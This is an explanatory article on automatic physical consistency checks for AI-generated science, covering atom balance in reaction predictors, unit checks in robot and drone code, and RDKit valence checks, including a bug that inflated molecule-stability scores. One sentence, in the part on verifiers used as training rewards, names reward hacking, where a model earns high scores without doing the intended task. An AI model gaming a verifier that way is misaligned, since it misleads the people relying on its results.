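# Physical consistency checks on AI-generated science and engineering

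## What is a physical consistency check, and what does passing one prove?

Scientists and engineers now use AI systems to propose molecules and crystals, predict chemical reactions, simulate flows of air and water, and design structures. These systems learn from examples that obey the laws of nature, but ordinary training does not guarantee that their outputs will obey them too. Suppose a chemist asks one what happens when methane burns in plenty of air, and it returns CH₄ + O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O. The products are correct and every formula names a real substance, but the left side has two oxygen atoms and the right side has four. Chemical reactions do not create atoms, so the reaction as written is impossible.

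Some real reaction predictors make this error in most of their answers. Joung, Fong and colleagues trained Graph2SMILES, a model that writes out a reaction's products as text, on more than a million balanced reaction steps (*Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, 2025). Only 31.4% of its predictions had the same heavy atoms (everything except hydrogen) on both sides, and only 14.3% also conserved protons and electrons.

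A physical consistency check is an automatic test of whether an output obeys a known physical or chemical constraint. For the methane equation, a few lines of code can count the atoms of each element on each side and check that the totals match. The code needs no information about combustion and no correct answer to compare against. This matters in research, where the correct answer is often still unknown.

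### A necessary condition

Every correct reaction equation balances, so an equation that does not balance contains an error, though a balanced equation can still be wrong. For example, 2 CH₄ + O₂ → 2 CH₃OH balances, and the reaction it describes releases energy, but it is the wrong equation for methane burning in plenty of air, which produces carbon dioxide and water.

Failing a check shows that an output is wrong only if the check itself is right. The code may have a bug, the tolerance may be too tight, or the constraint may not apply to what the output is meant to describe. For instance, many reaction predictors give only the main product and leave out by-products such as water. A check that atoms balance would reject nearly all of their answers, including those a chemist would accept.

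In a comparison by Joung and colleagues, passing a conservation check helped but did not settle which reaction mechanism was correct. Their model, FlowER, moves electrons around among a fixed set of atoms, so it cannot create or destroy either. Its first-ranked reaction pathway matched the recorded one 88.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for Graph2SMILES. FlowER did better only when they counted two or more candidate pathways.

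### Why content filters do not do this job

Language models usually come with guardrails, programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. In *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*, Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024) judged general-purpose guardrails insufficient for scientific work. Their comparison of existing products covers hallucination, fairness, privacy, robustness, toxicity, legality, unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty, but has no category for units, atom counts or conservation. The additions they propose for science also mostly concern text: whether a statement is up to date, suits the field or region in question, and credits its sources. They use "verification" to mean comparison with established sources, and a new molecule or a simulated pressure field has no source to compare it with.

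*Guardrails*, from the NASA research group IMPACT, similarly separates general safety components, which detect jailbreaks, harmful content and bias, from scientific ones, which score claims against supporting evidence and classify risks. The group's list of components, which it calls non-exhaustive, includes no physics test. *PhysDox* (2026), a study of AI-written protocols for physiological sensors, found the same gap in the standard hallucination benchmarks, which test for fabricated entities, citations and facts but not for whether a generated protocol satisfies physical constraints.

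The faulty methane equation would probably pass all of these checks, because it is not toxic, contains no private information, and matches any encyclopaedia in showing that methane burns to carbon dioxide and water.

### What the checks test

The simplest physical consistency check is a unit check, which tests whether both sides of an equation have the same physical dimensions. A formula that sets a force equal to an energy, for instance, must be wrong. *PhysMiner* (2026), an AI system that analyses flow components, has a review stage that applies this check to every new equation. A unit check can't detect a wrong numerical factor. For example, 5mv² has the same dimensions as the correct formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², so it would pass.

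Balance checks count atoms and electric charge. In table salt, NaCl, the charges of sodium (+1) and chlorine (−1) cancel, but NaCl₂ would have a net charge of −1. Valence checks count the bonds on each atom, normally four for carbon and two for neutral oxygen. Geometry checks look for atoms that overlap or bonds that are far too long or short. An output can pass one check and fail another. For example, FlowER conserves every atom and electron but still occasionally produces an oxygen with four bonds.

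A conservation law is a rule that the amount of a quantity such as mass, energy or charge in a system changes only by what flows in or out. Checking conservation laws suits simulations, where a program can add up the quantity at each moment and compare the change with the flows.

Thermodynamic stability is a looser test. A program compares the energy of a proposed material with that of competing substances made from the same elements. If the material's energy is much higher, it would tend to turn into them. Failing this test is evidence of a problem but doesn't prove one. Diamond, for example, exists even though it is less stable than graphite at room pressure.

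Engineers use the term "physical consistency" even more broadly. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, a 2026 review of models that predict how machines wear out, found papers that call a model physically consistent if its predictions never show damage healing, keep a battery's charge between 0 and 1, or never give a crack a negative length. The review concludes that researchers often claim consistency without a shared definition of it. The claim therefore means little unless they list the constraints they tested.

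### Residuals, and how much they leave open

Most of these outputs come from two kinds of model. A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data, such as new molecules. A surrogate model approximates a physics simulation with less computation. For example, an engineer can give it the shape of a car and get the air pressure over the body in seconds. Some generative models are also used as surrogates. A typical surrogate returns a prediction for any input. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, documentation for the company's physics software, describes a model trained on one style of car body. When given a different style, the model still produces a plausible pressure field, but the error is much larger and there is no visible sign of it.

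For continuous quantities like pressure, a check computes a residual, the amount by which an output fails to satisfy an equation it should obey. If a surrogate predicts that 10.0 kilograms of water enter a pipe junction each second and 9.7 leave, with none accumulating, the mass residual is 0.3 kilograms per second. Someone has to choose a tolerance, because conventional simulations and the training data they supply also have small residuals. NVIDIA advises that a high residual makes a prediction suspect, but a low one does not prove it correct. Its experimental toolset, *Guardrails*, combines residuals with a screen for unfamiliar input shapes.

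Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, formalize the point about low residuals. They consider all the rules of motion that a model might have learned and keep those for which every tested residual is zero. The true rule is in this set. Adding valid constraints may shrink this set but cannot enlarge it, and the remaining rules are not guaranteed to be close to the true one. They measure how far off a passing model could be by the distance from the true rule to the farthest rule still in the set, which can be infinite.

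A weight on a spring shows how a wrong model can pass an energy check. In suitable units, its energy is ½(x² + v²), where x is position and v is velocity, and its true motion follows dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x. Suppose a model has learned dx/dt = ωv and dv/dt = −ωx for some number ω. The energy changes at the rate x·ωv − v·ωx, which is zero whatever ω is. A model with ω = 5 oscillates five times too fast, a model with ω = 0 never moves, and both conserve energy exactly. If we also check that v is the rate at which x changes, only ω = 1 passes both checks. In this toy case, the two checks identify the dynamics completely. For the atmosphere, nobody can write down and test a complete list of constraints, and a program can evaluate even the known ones only at finite resolution in space and time.

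### Where a check can sit

A developer can impose a constraint softly or hard. A soft constraint is a penalty that discourages violations without ruling them out. Typically, the developer adds the residual to the error that training minimises. According to Kolli, Xenakis and colleagues (2026), in *SNAP-FM*, such penalties take little compute, but violations can grow when the model meets conditions unlike its training data. A hard constraint is a construction or correction step that prevents violations beyond numerical tolerance. The label "physics-informed" covers both kinds, so Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, sorts models by whether each property is guaranteed by construction, encouraged by a penalty, or only observed afterwards. The most popular models in that field are networks that map parameters directly to a simulated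 flow field, and they guarantee none of these properties by default.

The same test can enter at four points in the life of an output.

In the most familiar kind of physical consistency check, a model generates candidates and a program discards those that fail. Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, used language-model agents to set up and run simulations of crystal grains growing in copper. The agents wrote valid input files for all 25 tasks, and 19 of the simulations ran to completion with measurable grain growth. Of those, 15 fitted the known growth law and survived an agent called the Skeptic, which tries to falsify each finished run. The other four ran without crashing but failed the physics tests. Some systems also check earlier. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes checks that a simulation must pass before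 it starts, as well as an audit of the result.

A check can also act during generation, because many generative models build an output from random noise in small steps and a program can intervene along the way. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (2025) describes guidance as adding a penalty at these steps to steer the sample towards outputs that obey the constraint. Projection goes further and moves the output to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. For example, suppose three tanks hold 50, 30 and 20 kilograms, and a model given only the total of 100 predicts 60, 30 and 13, which adds up to 103. Projection subtracts one from each to give 59, 29 and 12. The residual is now zero, but the first figure is still 9 kilograms too high, and the second, which was right, is now wrong. Kolli and colleagues warn that a single projection at the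 end can distort the range of outputs a model produces, so at every step their method extrapolates to the finished output, projects it, and steps back to the current level of noise.

The check can serve as a reward in training. A program that decides whether an answer is accepted or rewarded is called a verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) trains language models to write physics solvers, using a reward that multiplies its factors together. Code that crashes, or returns the wrong shape or infinite values, scores zero. Other code receives an accuracy score on a hidden test case, scaled down according to the residual. Because the factors multiply, a tiny residual cannot make up for an inaccurate answer. Any reward of this sort creates a risk of reward hacking, or earning a high score from a verifier without doing what the task intended.

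Finally, the check can be a certificate that a design must obtain before anyone uses it. Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, and Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, argue that only a program separate from the model that proposed the design must be able to issue the certificate. The certificate shows only that the design satisfies the equations in that program. For example, Vyas and Stoev describe a drug suspension that satisfies the standard theory of particle clumping but may still fail in a laboratory, where forces outside that theory matter.

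### Counting the mistakes

A check can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance is a wrong output that passes; a false rejection is a correct output that fails. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 300 are wrong, and a check catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones. (The figures are inventions for illustration.)

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 665 | 35 | 700 |
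| Wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

The user receives 785 outputs, of which 120, about 15%, are wrong. Without the check, 30% would be wrong, so the check roughly halves the error rate but also rejects 35 good outputs.

The check passes 40% of the wrong outputs, and 15% of the outputs it passes are wrong. These percentages are easy to confuse, but the first describes the check, while the second depends as much on the model as on the check. If a worse model made 800 wrong outputs in 1,000, the same check would pass 320 of them and 190 right ones, so 63% of what the user received would be wrong. A user therefore can't judge from a published catch rate alone how far to trust an output that passed.

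Catch rates also don't simply add up, because two checks can catch the same errors. A second check that also catches 60% would cut the 120 remaining errors to 48 if it caught errors independently of the first, but it may remove almost none if it tests much the same property.

### Impossible, wrong or useless

A physical consistency check can catch outputs that are impossible, like the methane equation with its two extra oxygen atoms. It can't catch outputs that are possible but wrong, like the methanol equation, which breaks no law. If 180 of the 300 wrong outputs in the table break the law being tested, even a flawless test of that law can catch only 60% of them. Catching any of the other 120 requires a different constraint or an experiment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism, so even agreement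 with a measured value leaves some room for error.

An output can also be right but useless. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and at the time of publication laboratories had independently made 736 of them. The materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri later assessed whether proposed structures were new, could be made with current technology, and had a practical use. The overwhelming majority failed at least one of these criteria, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). A predicted crystal that repeats a known compound, or that nobody has a use for, may still be stable, in which case no physical check will flag it.

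## What do unit checks catch in equations and code?

Units are a human choice, so a correct formula has to give the same physical answer whether an engineer measures a robot's path in metres or centimetres. A formula that gives different physical answers contains an error, which a program can often find without any measurements.

### Dimensions as lists of exponents

Every physical quantity has a dimension, such as length or time, that does not depend on the unit used to measure it. The International System of Units has seven base dimensions: length, time, mass, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity. A program can write any other dimension as a list of exponents of these seven. Mechanics needs only the exponents of mass, length and time, which in that order are (0, 1, −1) for velocity (length divided by time) and (1, 1, −2) for force.

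Bobbin, Jones and colleagues (2025) set out the arithmetic of dimensions in *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*. Multiplying two quantities adds the exponents of their dimensions, and dividing subtracts them. Two quantities can be added or subtracted only if their exponents match, and the result has the same exponents. Logarithms, sines and exponentials accept only pure numbers, whose exponents are all zero.

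Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018), in *phys*, give an example of robot code that breaks the addition rule. The developer wanted the long side of a right-angled triangle, √(x·x + y·y), but typed a plus sign in place of the second multiplication sign:

√(x·x + y + y)

Both x and y are lengths, with dimensions (0, 1, 0). The product x·x is an area, (0, 2, 0), and y + y is a length, (0, 1, 0). The check fails because the code adds an area to a length.

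The code still compiles and runs. For sides of 3 and 4 metres, it returns 4.1 metres instead of 5, which is close enough to look plausible. With the same sides entered as 300 and 400 centimetres, it returns 301 centimetres, or about 3 metres. A unit check detects this kind of error, where the answer depends on the choice of unit.

The exponents also show why a unit check misses a wrong numerical factor, as it did with 5mv² earlier. In E = mv², which lacks the factor ½, mass is (1, 0, 0) and v² is (0, 2, −2), so the right side is (1, 2, −2), the same as energy. The equation gives twice the true energy in every system of units, so changing units never exposes the mistake.

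### The Mars Climate Orbiter

Metres and feet have the same dimension, so a check that compares only the exponents of dimensions can't tell them apart. The standard example of this kind of mix-up is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its builder, Lockheed Martin, supplied data in pound-seconds, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) read the numbers as newton-seconds, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*.

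Pound-force seconds and newton-seconds are both units of impulse, the force of a thruster multiplied by the time it fires. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the navigation software treated values in pound-force seconds as newton-seconds, so it underestimated the effect of the firings on the trajectory by a factor of 4.45.

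A dimension check would have passed these numbers, because both units have the exponents (1, 1, −1). A unit check inside each program might also have missed the error, because the numbers were passed from one program to the other in a file without units attached. The interface specification required metric units, but NASA (2009) later explained that no testing had confirmed that the software met this requirement. The team also failed to recognise several anomalies during the flight that were hints of the problem.

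### How programs keep track of units

Some programming languages make the unit part of a variable's type, so the compiler can check units before the program runs. In F#, a programmer can declare one variable in metres and another in seconds, and the compiler will report an error if the code adds them. The boost::units library does something similar for C++.

Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, describes a small language in which quantities can be added only if they have the same units, not just the same dimensions, so adding metres to feet is an error until the programmer writes a conversion. But the conversion can be wrong. Allen cites an equation in a widely used weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶.

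His language can catch some of these mistakes by comparing the declared conversions. Suppose a programmer declares that a yard is 3 feet, that a foot is 0.3048 metres and, by a typing error, that a yard is 0.9 metres. Converting through feet gives 0.9144 metres for a yard, so the declarations conflict and the checker rejects them. If there were only one declaration for the foot and it was wrong, the checker would accept it because no other declaration would conflict with it.

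Run-time libraries, such as pint for Python, attach a unit to each value and check operations as the program runs. This slows the program, and the check finds a faulty line only if that line runs.

Both methods require programmers to state their units, but few do. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) examined 213 open-source robot systems and found that only three used boost::units and none used a language with built-in units. Researchers therefore built analysers that infer the units automatically.

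### What analysers found in robots and drones

Ore's team wrote an analyser called Phriky for programs that use the Robot Operating System, a popular set of shared robot software. The system's standard messages have fields with documented units, such as metres per second for forward speed. The team spent three to four days recording the units of 246 of these fields. Phriky starts from these units, follows the values through assignments and calculations, and reports any addition or comparison of unlike units, or any variable that receives two different units.

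Phriky found unit inconsistencies in 11% of the 213 systems it checked. When every unit in an expression was known, 40 of its 46 alarms were correct, compared with only 64 of 171 when some units were unknown. The six false alarms in the first group all came from correct code for vector products, which deliberately stores an area as a length.

Some of the true alarms were also harmless, such as those raised when a programmer had reused a variable for a different quantity. The team showed eight examples to ten robotics researchers and asked whether each was a problem. Of the 80 answers, 56% were yes, 34% maybe and 10% no.

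Phriky could not assign units to most ordinary variables. Its successor, Phys, also uses variable names, treating a name that contains "speed" as a sign that the variable probably holds metres per second. It combines such hints as probabilities. Kate and colleagues found that one robot's code subtracted a speed in metres per second from a wheel's rate of rotation. The wheels turned in the right direction but at the wrong speed, an error that engineers tend to blame on the motor controller and try to correct by tuning.

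Phys flagged 990 of 28,484 files. The researchers checked 60 of these by hand and judged 156 of the 190 alarms in them correct. Phriky raised 78 alarms in the same 60 files, of which 75 were correct. The researchers chose only files that Phys had flagged, so the comparison of how many faults each tool found favours Phys.

Neither tool distinguishes centimetres from metres. Taylor, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SA4U*, describe a function in the drone software ArduPilot that subtracted a distance in metres from one in centimetres, so the drone could fail to recognise that it would pass too close to an obstacle. Their analyser, SA4U, records the size of each unit as well as its dimension. It also records the frame of reference from which a program measures a direction, such as the vehicle or the sensor. To identify units, it runs the drone in a simulator and compares the program's variables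 with known physical values. For example, a variable that always roughly equals the simulated altitude in metres is probably an altitude in metres.

SA4U found 14 new faults in ArduPilot and another drone program, PX4. Phys found none of them. Most involved frames of reference.

| Analyser | Alarms checked | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Phriky, all units known | 46 | 40 (87%) |
| Phriky, some units unknown | 171 | 64 (37%) |
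| Phys | 190 | 156 (82%) |
| SA4U | 32 | 20 (63%) |

These percentages measure how often an alarm is right. Nobody knows how many faults the code contained, so we can't tell how many the analysers missed. The only evidence of that is a small test in which SA4U found five of six known faults.

### Unit errors from language models

All three analysers predate the widespread use of language models to write code, and there is little evidence on how often the models make the same mistakes. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira and Vieira, 2026) analysed 86,726 faulty programs from seven models, but only programs that failed to compile or crashed. Code that adds metres to square metres usually compiles and runs without crashing, so the study would leave out most such errors.

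*Text2Model* (2025) tests language models on writing simulations of chemical reactors. Two of its eight error types concern units. One is incorrectly converting a value from the user's request, and the other is using inconsistent units within the equations, such as joules in one term and calories in another.

*CMPhysBench* (2025) classified the errors that language models made on condensed matter physics problems. Unit errors were under 2% of the total, while mathematical and logical errors typically made up 20–30%, and misuse of physical concepts was another major category. A unit check might still catch more than 2% of the wrong answers, since a model that picks the wrong formula may also get the wrong dimensions. But the figures suggest that most wrong answers are not simple unit errors, so developers who add a unit check, as the Judge Agent's developers did for simulations, also need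 other tests.

### Searching for equations

Unit checks are also useful in symbolic regression, where a program searches for a formula that fits measured data. The number of possible formulas is enormous, but many add quantities with incompatible units, and the program can discard those before comparing them with the data.

*Enhancing Symbolic Regression with Quality-Diversity and Physics-Inspired Constraints* (2025) represents each formula as a tree and assigns a dimension to every part. For example, the program may take the sine of a ratio of two masses, which is a pure number, but not the sine of a single mass. In *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026), pruning removed 71.3% of candidates, most of them through unit rules.

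The rules for consistent units are linear equations in the exponents of the dimensions, so a program can solve them together. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) does this for a whole formula before fitting any numbers, and rejects the formula if no assignment of dimensions works.

Fitted constants can weaken unit checks. If x is a distance and t is a time, c·x + t fails the check when c is a pure number. But if c can have units, the program can give it units of seconds per metre, and the formula passes. A search that allows this for every constant will reject very few formulas.

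Language models are now also used in these searches. In *InsightSR* (2026), a model infers the units of variables whose descriptions omit them, and the search then treats these guesses as constraints. A wrong guess could exclude the correct formula. *SymbolicLM* (2026) includes the rules of dimensional consistency in the model's instructions. The model can still break them, so a separate check of its answer remains useful.

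Dimensional analysis can sometimes supply most of a formula by itself. Suppose the period T of a pendulum depends on its length l, its mass m, the gravitational acceleration g and the starting angle. The angle is a pure number, so the other three must combine to give a time:

T ∝ lᵃ · gᵇ · mᶜ

The left side contains no mass, so c = 0. Lengths must cancel, so a + b = 0. The exponent of time is −2b on the right and 1 on the left, so b = −½ and a = ½. The period is therefore √(l/g) multiplied by some function of the angle. For small swings that function is 2π, but *Dynamical Spreading Under Power Law Potential* (2025) explains that this number has to come from an experiment or from solving the equation of motion.

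This is an instance of the Buckingham Π theorem. A relationship among p quantities reduces to a relationship among p − r dimensionless combinations, where r is the number of independent dimensions. The pendulum has five quantities and three dimensions, which leaves two combinations: T√(g/l) and the angle. The square of the first combination, or its product with the angle, is also dimensionless and could be used instead. *AI Buckingham* (2026) notes that the theorem permits infinitely many such combinations and gives no reason to prefer one, so its system uses data to choose among them.

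### Dimensional analysis in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Bobbin and colleagues used one called Lean to make dimensions part of the definition of a physical quantity, so that Lean accepts a sum only if both terms have the same dimension. They applied this to the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy between two particles at distance r:

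V = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

Here ε is an energy and σ is a length. Lean confirmed that V is an energy, and the team proved that it is zero when r = σ. Both results would still hold if the two terms in the brackets were swapped, a serious mistake that would make particles repel each other at long range and collapse together at short range. The swap would change the sign of the force between the particles, which the team also derived.

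The published code also contains a mistake that Lean did not flag. It declares the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, without the dimension of mass, although the paper's table of units includes the kilogram. The declared dimension and the value beside it both omit mass, so they agree. The error would show up if someone used the constant to convert a temperature to an energy, because the dimensions of the two sides would not match.

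In *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) describe two ways to build trust in a definition, expert review and this kind of discovery through use. They stress that a checked proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its definitions, and that someone still has to judge whether the definitions describe the intended physics. Their example defines kinetic energy as ½mv² and proves that it is never negative, but the same theorem would hold for the wrong formula, mv².

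### What passes a unit check and is still wrong

| Kind of error | What passes | What is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pure number | E = mv² | E = ½mv² |
| Wrong sign | Final speed = initial speed − acceleration × time | Final speed = initial speed + acceleration × time |
| Different quantities with the same dimension | Adding a torque of 5 newton-metres to an energy of 5 joules | The sum has no physical meaning |
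| Degrees used as radians | sin(30) = −0.99 | sin(30°) = 0.5 |
| Temperature offset | Heating a sealed gas from 20 °C to 40 °C doubles its pressure | Its pressure rises by about 7% |
| Wrong constant | Using the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², for a pendulum on Earth | 9.81 m/s² |

Developers can close some of these gaps by giving the checker more information. The temperature error arises because gas pressure depends on temperature measured from absolute zero, and 20 °C is 293 kelvin. Systems that convert units only by multiplication, such as Allen's, can't convert Celsius to kelvin, which requires adding 273.15. A checker would need to treat temperature readings and temperature differences as separate types.

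Angles are harder to check because a radian is a length divided by a length, so a basic checker can't distinguish it from any other pure number. If we make the radian a base unit, torque becomes joules per radian and no longer matches energy. But then the correct formula for arc length, radius times angle, gives metre-radians and fails. As a compromise, Phriky ignores radians in multiplication but doesn't allow adding them to anything else. This lets arc-length formulas pass, but it also misses errors where a quantity is wrongly multiplied by an angle.

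No system of units can catch a missing ½, a reversed sign or a wrong value for a constant with the right units, because these errors multiply terms by pure numbers, which does not change their units. To find them, a program has to compare the formula's output with a known answer, such as the measured period of a pendulum.

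## How do programs test whether a generated molecule could exist?

Each element forms a characteristic number of bonds, so a program can test a proposed molecule by adding up the bonds on each atom and checking whether the element allows that total. The sum is easy for most atoms but harder for charged atoms and for rings like benzene, where a mistake distorted the published scores of several AI models.

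### Counting bonds

An atom's valence is the sum of the orders of its bonds, where a single bond counts as 1, a double bond as 2 and a triple bond as 3. Neutral carbon normally has a valence of 4, nitrogen 3, oxygen 2 and hydrogen 1. In carbon dioxide, O=C=O, the carbon has two double bonds, giving it a valence of 4, and each oxygen has one, giving it a valence of 2.

The number of bonds an atom can form depends on its charge. Chemists give each atom a formal charge, the charge it would have if the two atoms in every bond split the bond's electrons equally. The nitrogen in an ammonium ion, NH₄⁺, has four bonds and a formal charge of +1, which is normal, but a nitrogen with four bonds and no formal charge is an error. A valence check therefore has to look up the element, charge and valence together.

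Benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms, each with one hydrogen. The six bonds in the ring are identical and lie between single and double, though chemists often draw them as alternating single and double bonds. Programs often count each of these aromatic bonds as 1.5 bonds. A program can also convert the ring to alternating single and double bonds, a step called kekulisation.

The definition of an aromatic ring is partly a convention. According to the documentation of RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit that many AI developers use, chemists cannot agree on a definition, so the toolkit applies an arbitrary set of rules.

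### Molecules as text

Language models usually write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, = and # stand for double and triple bonds, and most hydrogens are implied, so CCO is ethanol. Parentheses enclose branches. A pair of matching digits marks two atoms that bond to close a ring, and lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms, so benzene is c1ccccc1.

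A single missing digit or bracket makes the whole string unreadable. *Representation of Molecules by Sequences of Instructions* traces this weakness to the use of paired symbols. *UnCorrupt SMILES* sorts models' invalid strings into six categories: syntax errors, unclosed rings, unmatched parentheses, two bonds between the same pair of atoms, impossible aromatic systems, and atoms with too many bonds. The last two are errors of chemistry, while the others are mostly faults in the notation.

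### What RDKit tests, and what it repairs

When RDKit reads a molecule, it normally "sanitises" it. The documentation for MolVS, a library built on RDKit, lists the steps. RDKit first rewrites a few chemical groups into a standard form. It then calculates the valence of every atom and stops if any valence is not allowed. Next it finds the rings and tries to kekulise them, which means writing their aromatic bonds as single and double bonds, and stops if no arrangement works. Finally it marks unpaired electrons and labels the aromatic bonds by its own rules.

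RDKit's introductory guide gives an example of each kind of failure. CO(C)C has an oxygen bonded to three carbons, one more bond than oxygen allows. c1cc1 is a ring of three aromatic carbons. Each carbon needs one double bond, but a double bond joins two carbons, so the third is left without one.

Some of the repairs are harmless. Many chemists draw a nitro group as N(=O)=O, which gives nitrogen a valence of 5. RDKit silently changes this to [N+](=O)[O-], where the nitrogen has a valence of 4 and a positive charge. Both notations describe the same group. RDKit treats azides and perchlorates similarly.

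SMILES leaves out most hydrogens, so RDKit adds as many as each atom needs. If a model omits a bond to a carbon atom, RDKit fills the gap with a hydrogen and the molecule passes the check. *GEOM-drugs revisited* (Nikitin, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) warns that RDKit may change hydrogen counts or aromatic bonds in this way, so the molecule that passes may differ from the one the model produced.

RDKit still makes some changes to a molecule when sanitisation is off. The RDKit blog post *sanitization and file parsing* (2025) shows a molecule whose central carbon is labelled as left- or right-handed. The carbon can't be either because it has two identical neighbours, so RDKit removes the label even with sanitisation off. RDKit also calculates valences without testing them, so a developer can't assume that the valences it reports have been checked.

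RDKit does not treat an atom with too few bonds as an error, so its validity check can be of very little use for models that place atoms in space. *Generating Physically Consistent Molecules with Energy-Based Models* (Griesbacher, Habring and colleagues, 2026) tested an early model of this kind called EDM. RDKit accepted 84.4% of its molecules, but only 1.0% had an allowed valence at every atom, and 57.6% were in disconnected pieces. Nearly all had at least one atom with too few bonds. A baseline labelled "Noise" in the same comparison had a validity score of 71.9%, although none of its molecules had an allowed valence at every atom.

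RDKit also rejects molecules that are nearly right. Pyrrole, a common ring in drugs, has four carbons and a nitrogen that carries a hydrogen. The four carbons pair up into two double bonds, and the nitrogen needs none. If a model writes the ring without stating that hydrogen (c1cccn1 instead of c1ccc[nH]1), RDKit tries to pair all five atoms into double bonds and fails. According to Blopig, a blog by protein researchers in Oxford, many rejected compounds have a possible structure but the wrong charge or number of hydrogens on some atom, most often a nitrogen.

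### The GEOM-Drugs error

Because RDKit repairs some errors, developers wanted a stricter test of what a model had produced. In 2022, Emiel Hoogeboom and colleagues proposed "molecule stability", the share of generated molecules in which every atom has a valence that occurs in the training data. Despite its name, the score does not measure whether a molecule would fall apart.

Developers often compute it for models trained on GEOM-Drugs, a collection of drug-like molecules that average 44 atoms. GEOM-Drugs is part of a larger dataset of 37 million three-dimensional molecular shapes, which Axelrod and Gómez-Bombarelli (2022) computed in *GEOM, energy-annotated molecular conformations for property prediction and molecular generation*.

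Nikitin and colleagues found that the code for MiDi, an influential early model, rounded each aromatic bond's contribution down from 1.5 to 1. The sums below show the effect on three carbon atoms.

| Neutral carbon atom | Aromatic bond = 1 | Aromatic bond = 1.5 | Correct valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In benzene: two aromatic bonds, one hydrogen | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| Where rings join: three aromatic bonds | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 4 |
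| Faulty: three single bonds and nothing else | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3, which is not allowed |

Rounding alone would have caused false rejections, because every benzene carbon would have had a calculated valence of 3. But MiDi's developers appear to have also used the faulty sum to build the table of allowed valences. The training data are full of benzene rings, so the table listed 3 as a normal valence for neutral carbon. Benzene therefore passed the check, but so did a carbon that was missing a bond. The table also allowed neutral nitrogen with a valence of 2.

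Other developers reused the code in EQGAT-Diff, SemlaFlow, Megalodon and FlowMol. The code for another model, JODO, calculated valences correctly but still used an unsuitable table.

Nikitin's team recalculated the scores twice. First they counted each aromatic bond as 1.5 but kept the old table. Then they replaced the table with one that records the number of aromatic bonds separately from the total order of the other bonds. In the new table, carbon may have two aromatic bonds plus a single bond, or three aromatic bonds and no others, so the program doesn't need a numerical order for aromatic bonds.

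| Model | Original score | Sum corrected, old table | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQGAT-Diff | 93.5% | 45.1% | 89.9% |
| JODO | 98.1% | 51.7% | 96.3% |
| Megalodon-quick | 96.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% |
| SemlaFlow | 98.0% | 60.8% | 96.9% |
| FlowMol2 | 95.9% | 59.4% | 94.4% |
| Megalodon-flow | 99.0% | 63.2% | 98.7% |

The half-corrected check is the worst of the three. It rejects around half of the molecules, mostly wrongly, because the bonds on a carbon where rings join now add up to 4.5, a value that isn't in the old table.

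The full correction lowers the scores by only 0.3 to 3.6 percentage points, and the ranking of the models hardly changes. But these models fail rarely, so small differences matter. JODO's failures rise from 1.9% to 3.7% of its molecules, so the old check missed about half of the failures.

To remove the source of the problem, the team also converted every aromatic ring in the dataset to alternating single and double bonds and retrained the models. The share of generated molecules that were both valid and in one piece rose for most models, for example from 74.6% to 86.1% for FlowMol2.

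A table learned from data also contains the data's errors. In 0.18% of the GEOM-Drugs molecules, the program that computed the shapes had broken the molecule apart, leaving carbons with two bonds and hydrogens with none. Unless someone removes these molecules, the table will list such atoms as allowed. Even the corrected table in the preprint by Nikitin and colleagues lists valences of 2, 3 and 6 for neutral sulfur, although chemists normally expect 2, 4 or 6. Under that table, a sulfoxide (a group found in many drugs) would pass if a model wrote it with charges on the sulfur and oxygen, but fail if the model wrote it with a double bond between them.

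### When real molecules fail

The simplest way to measure a check's false rejections is to run it on molecules already known to be real. An older check used with the GEOM-Drugs dataset infers single, double and triple bonds by comparing the distances between atoms with a table of typical bond lengths, then adds up each atom's bonds to get its valence. Only 86.5% of the atoms in the dataset itself pass. A molecule fails if any of its atoms fails, so only 2.8% of the molecules pass.

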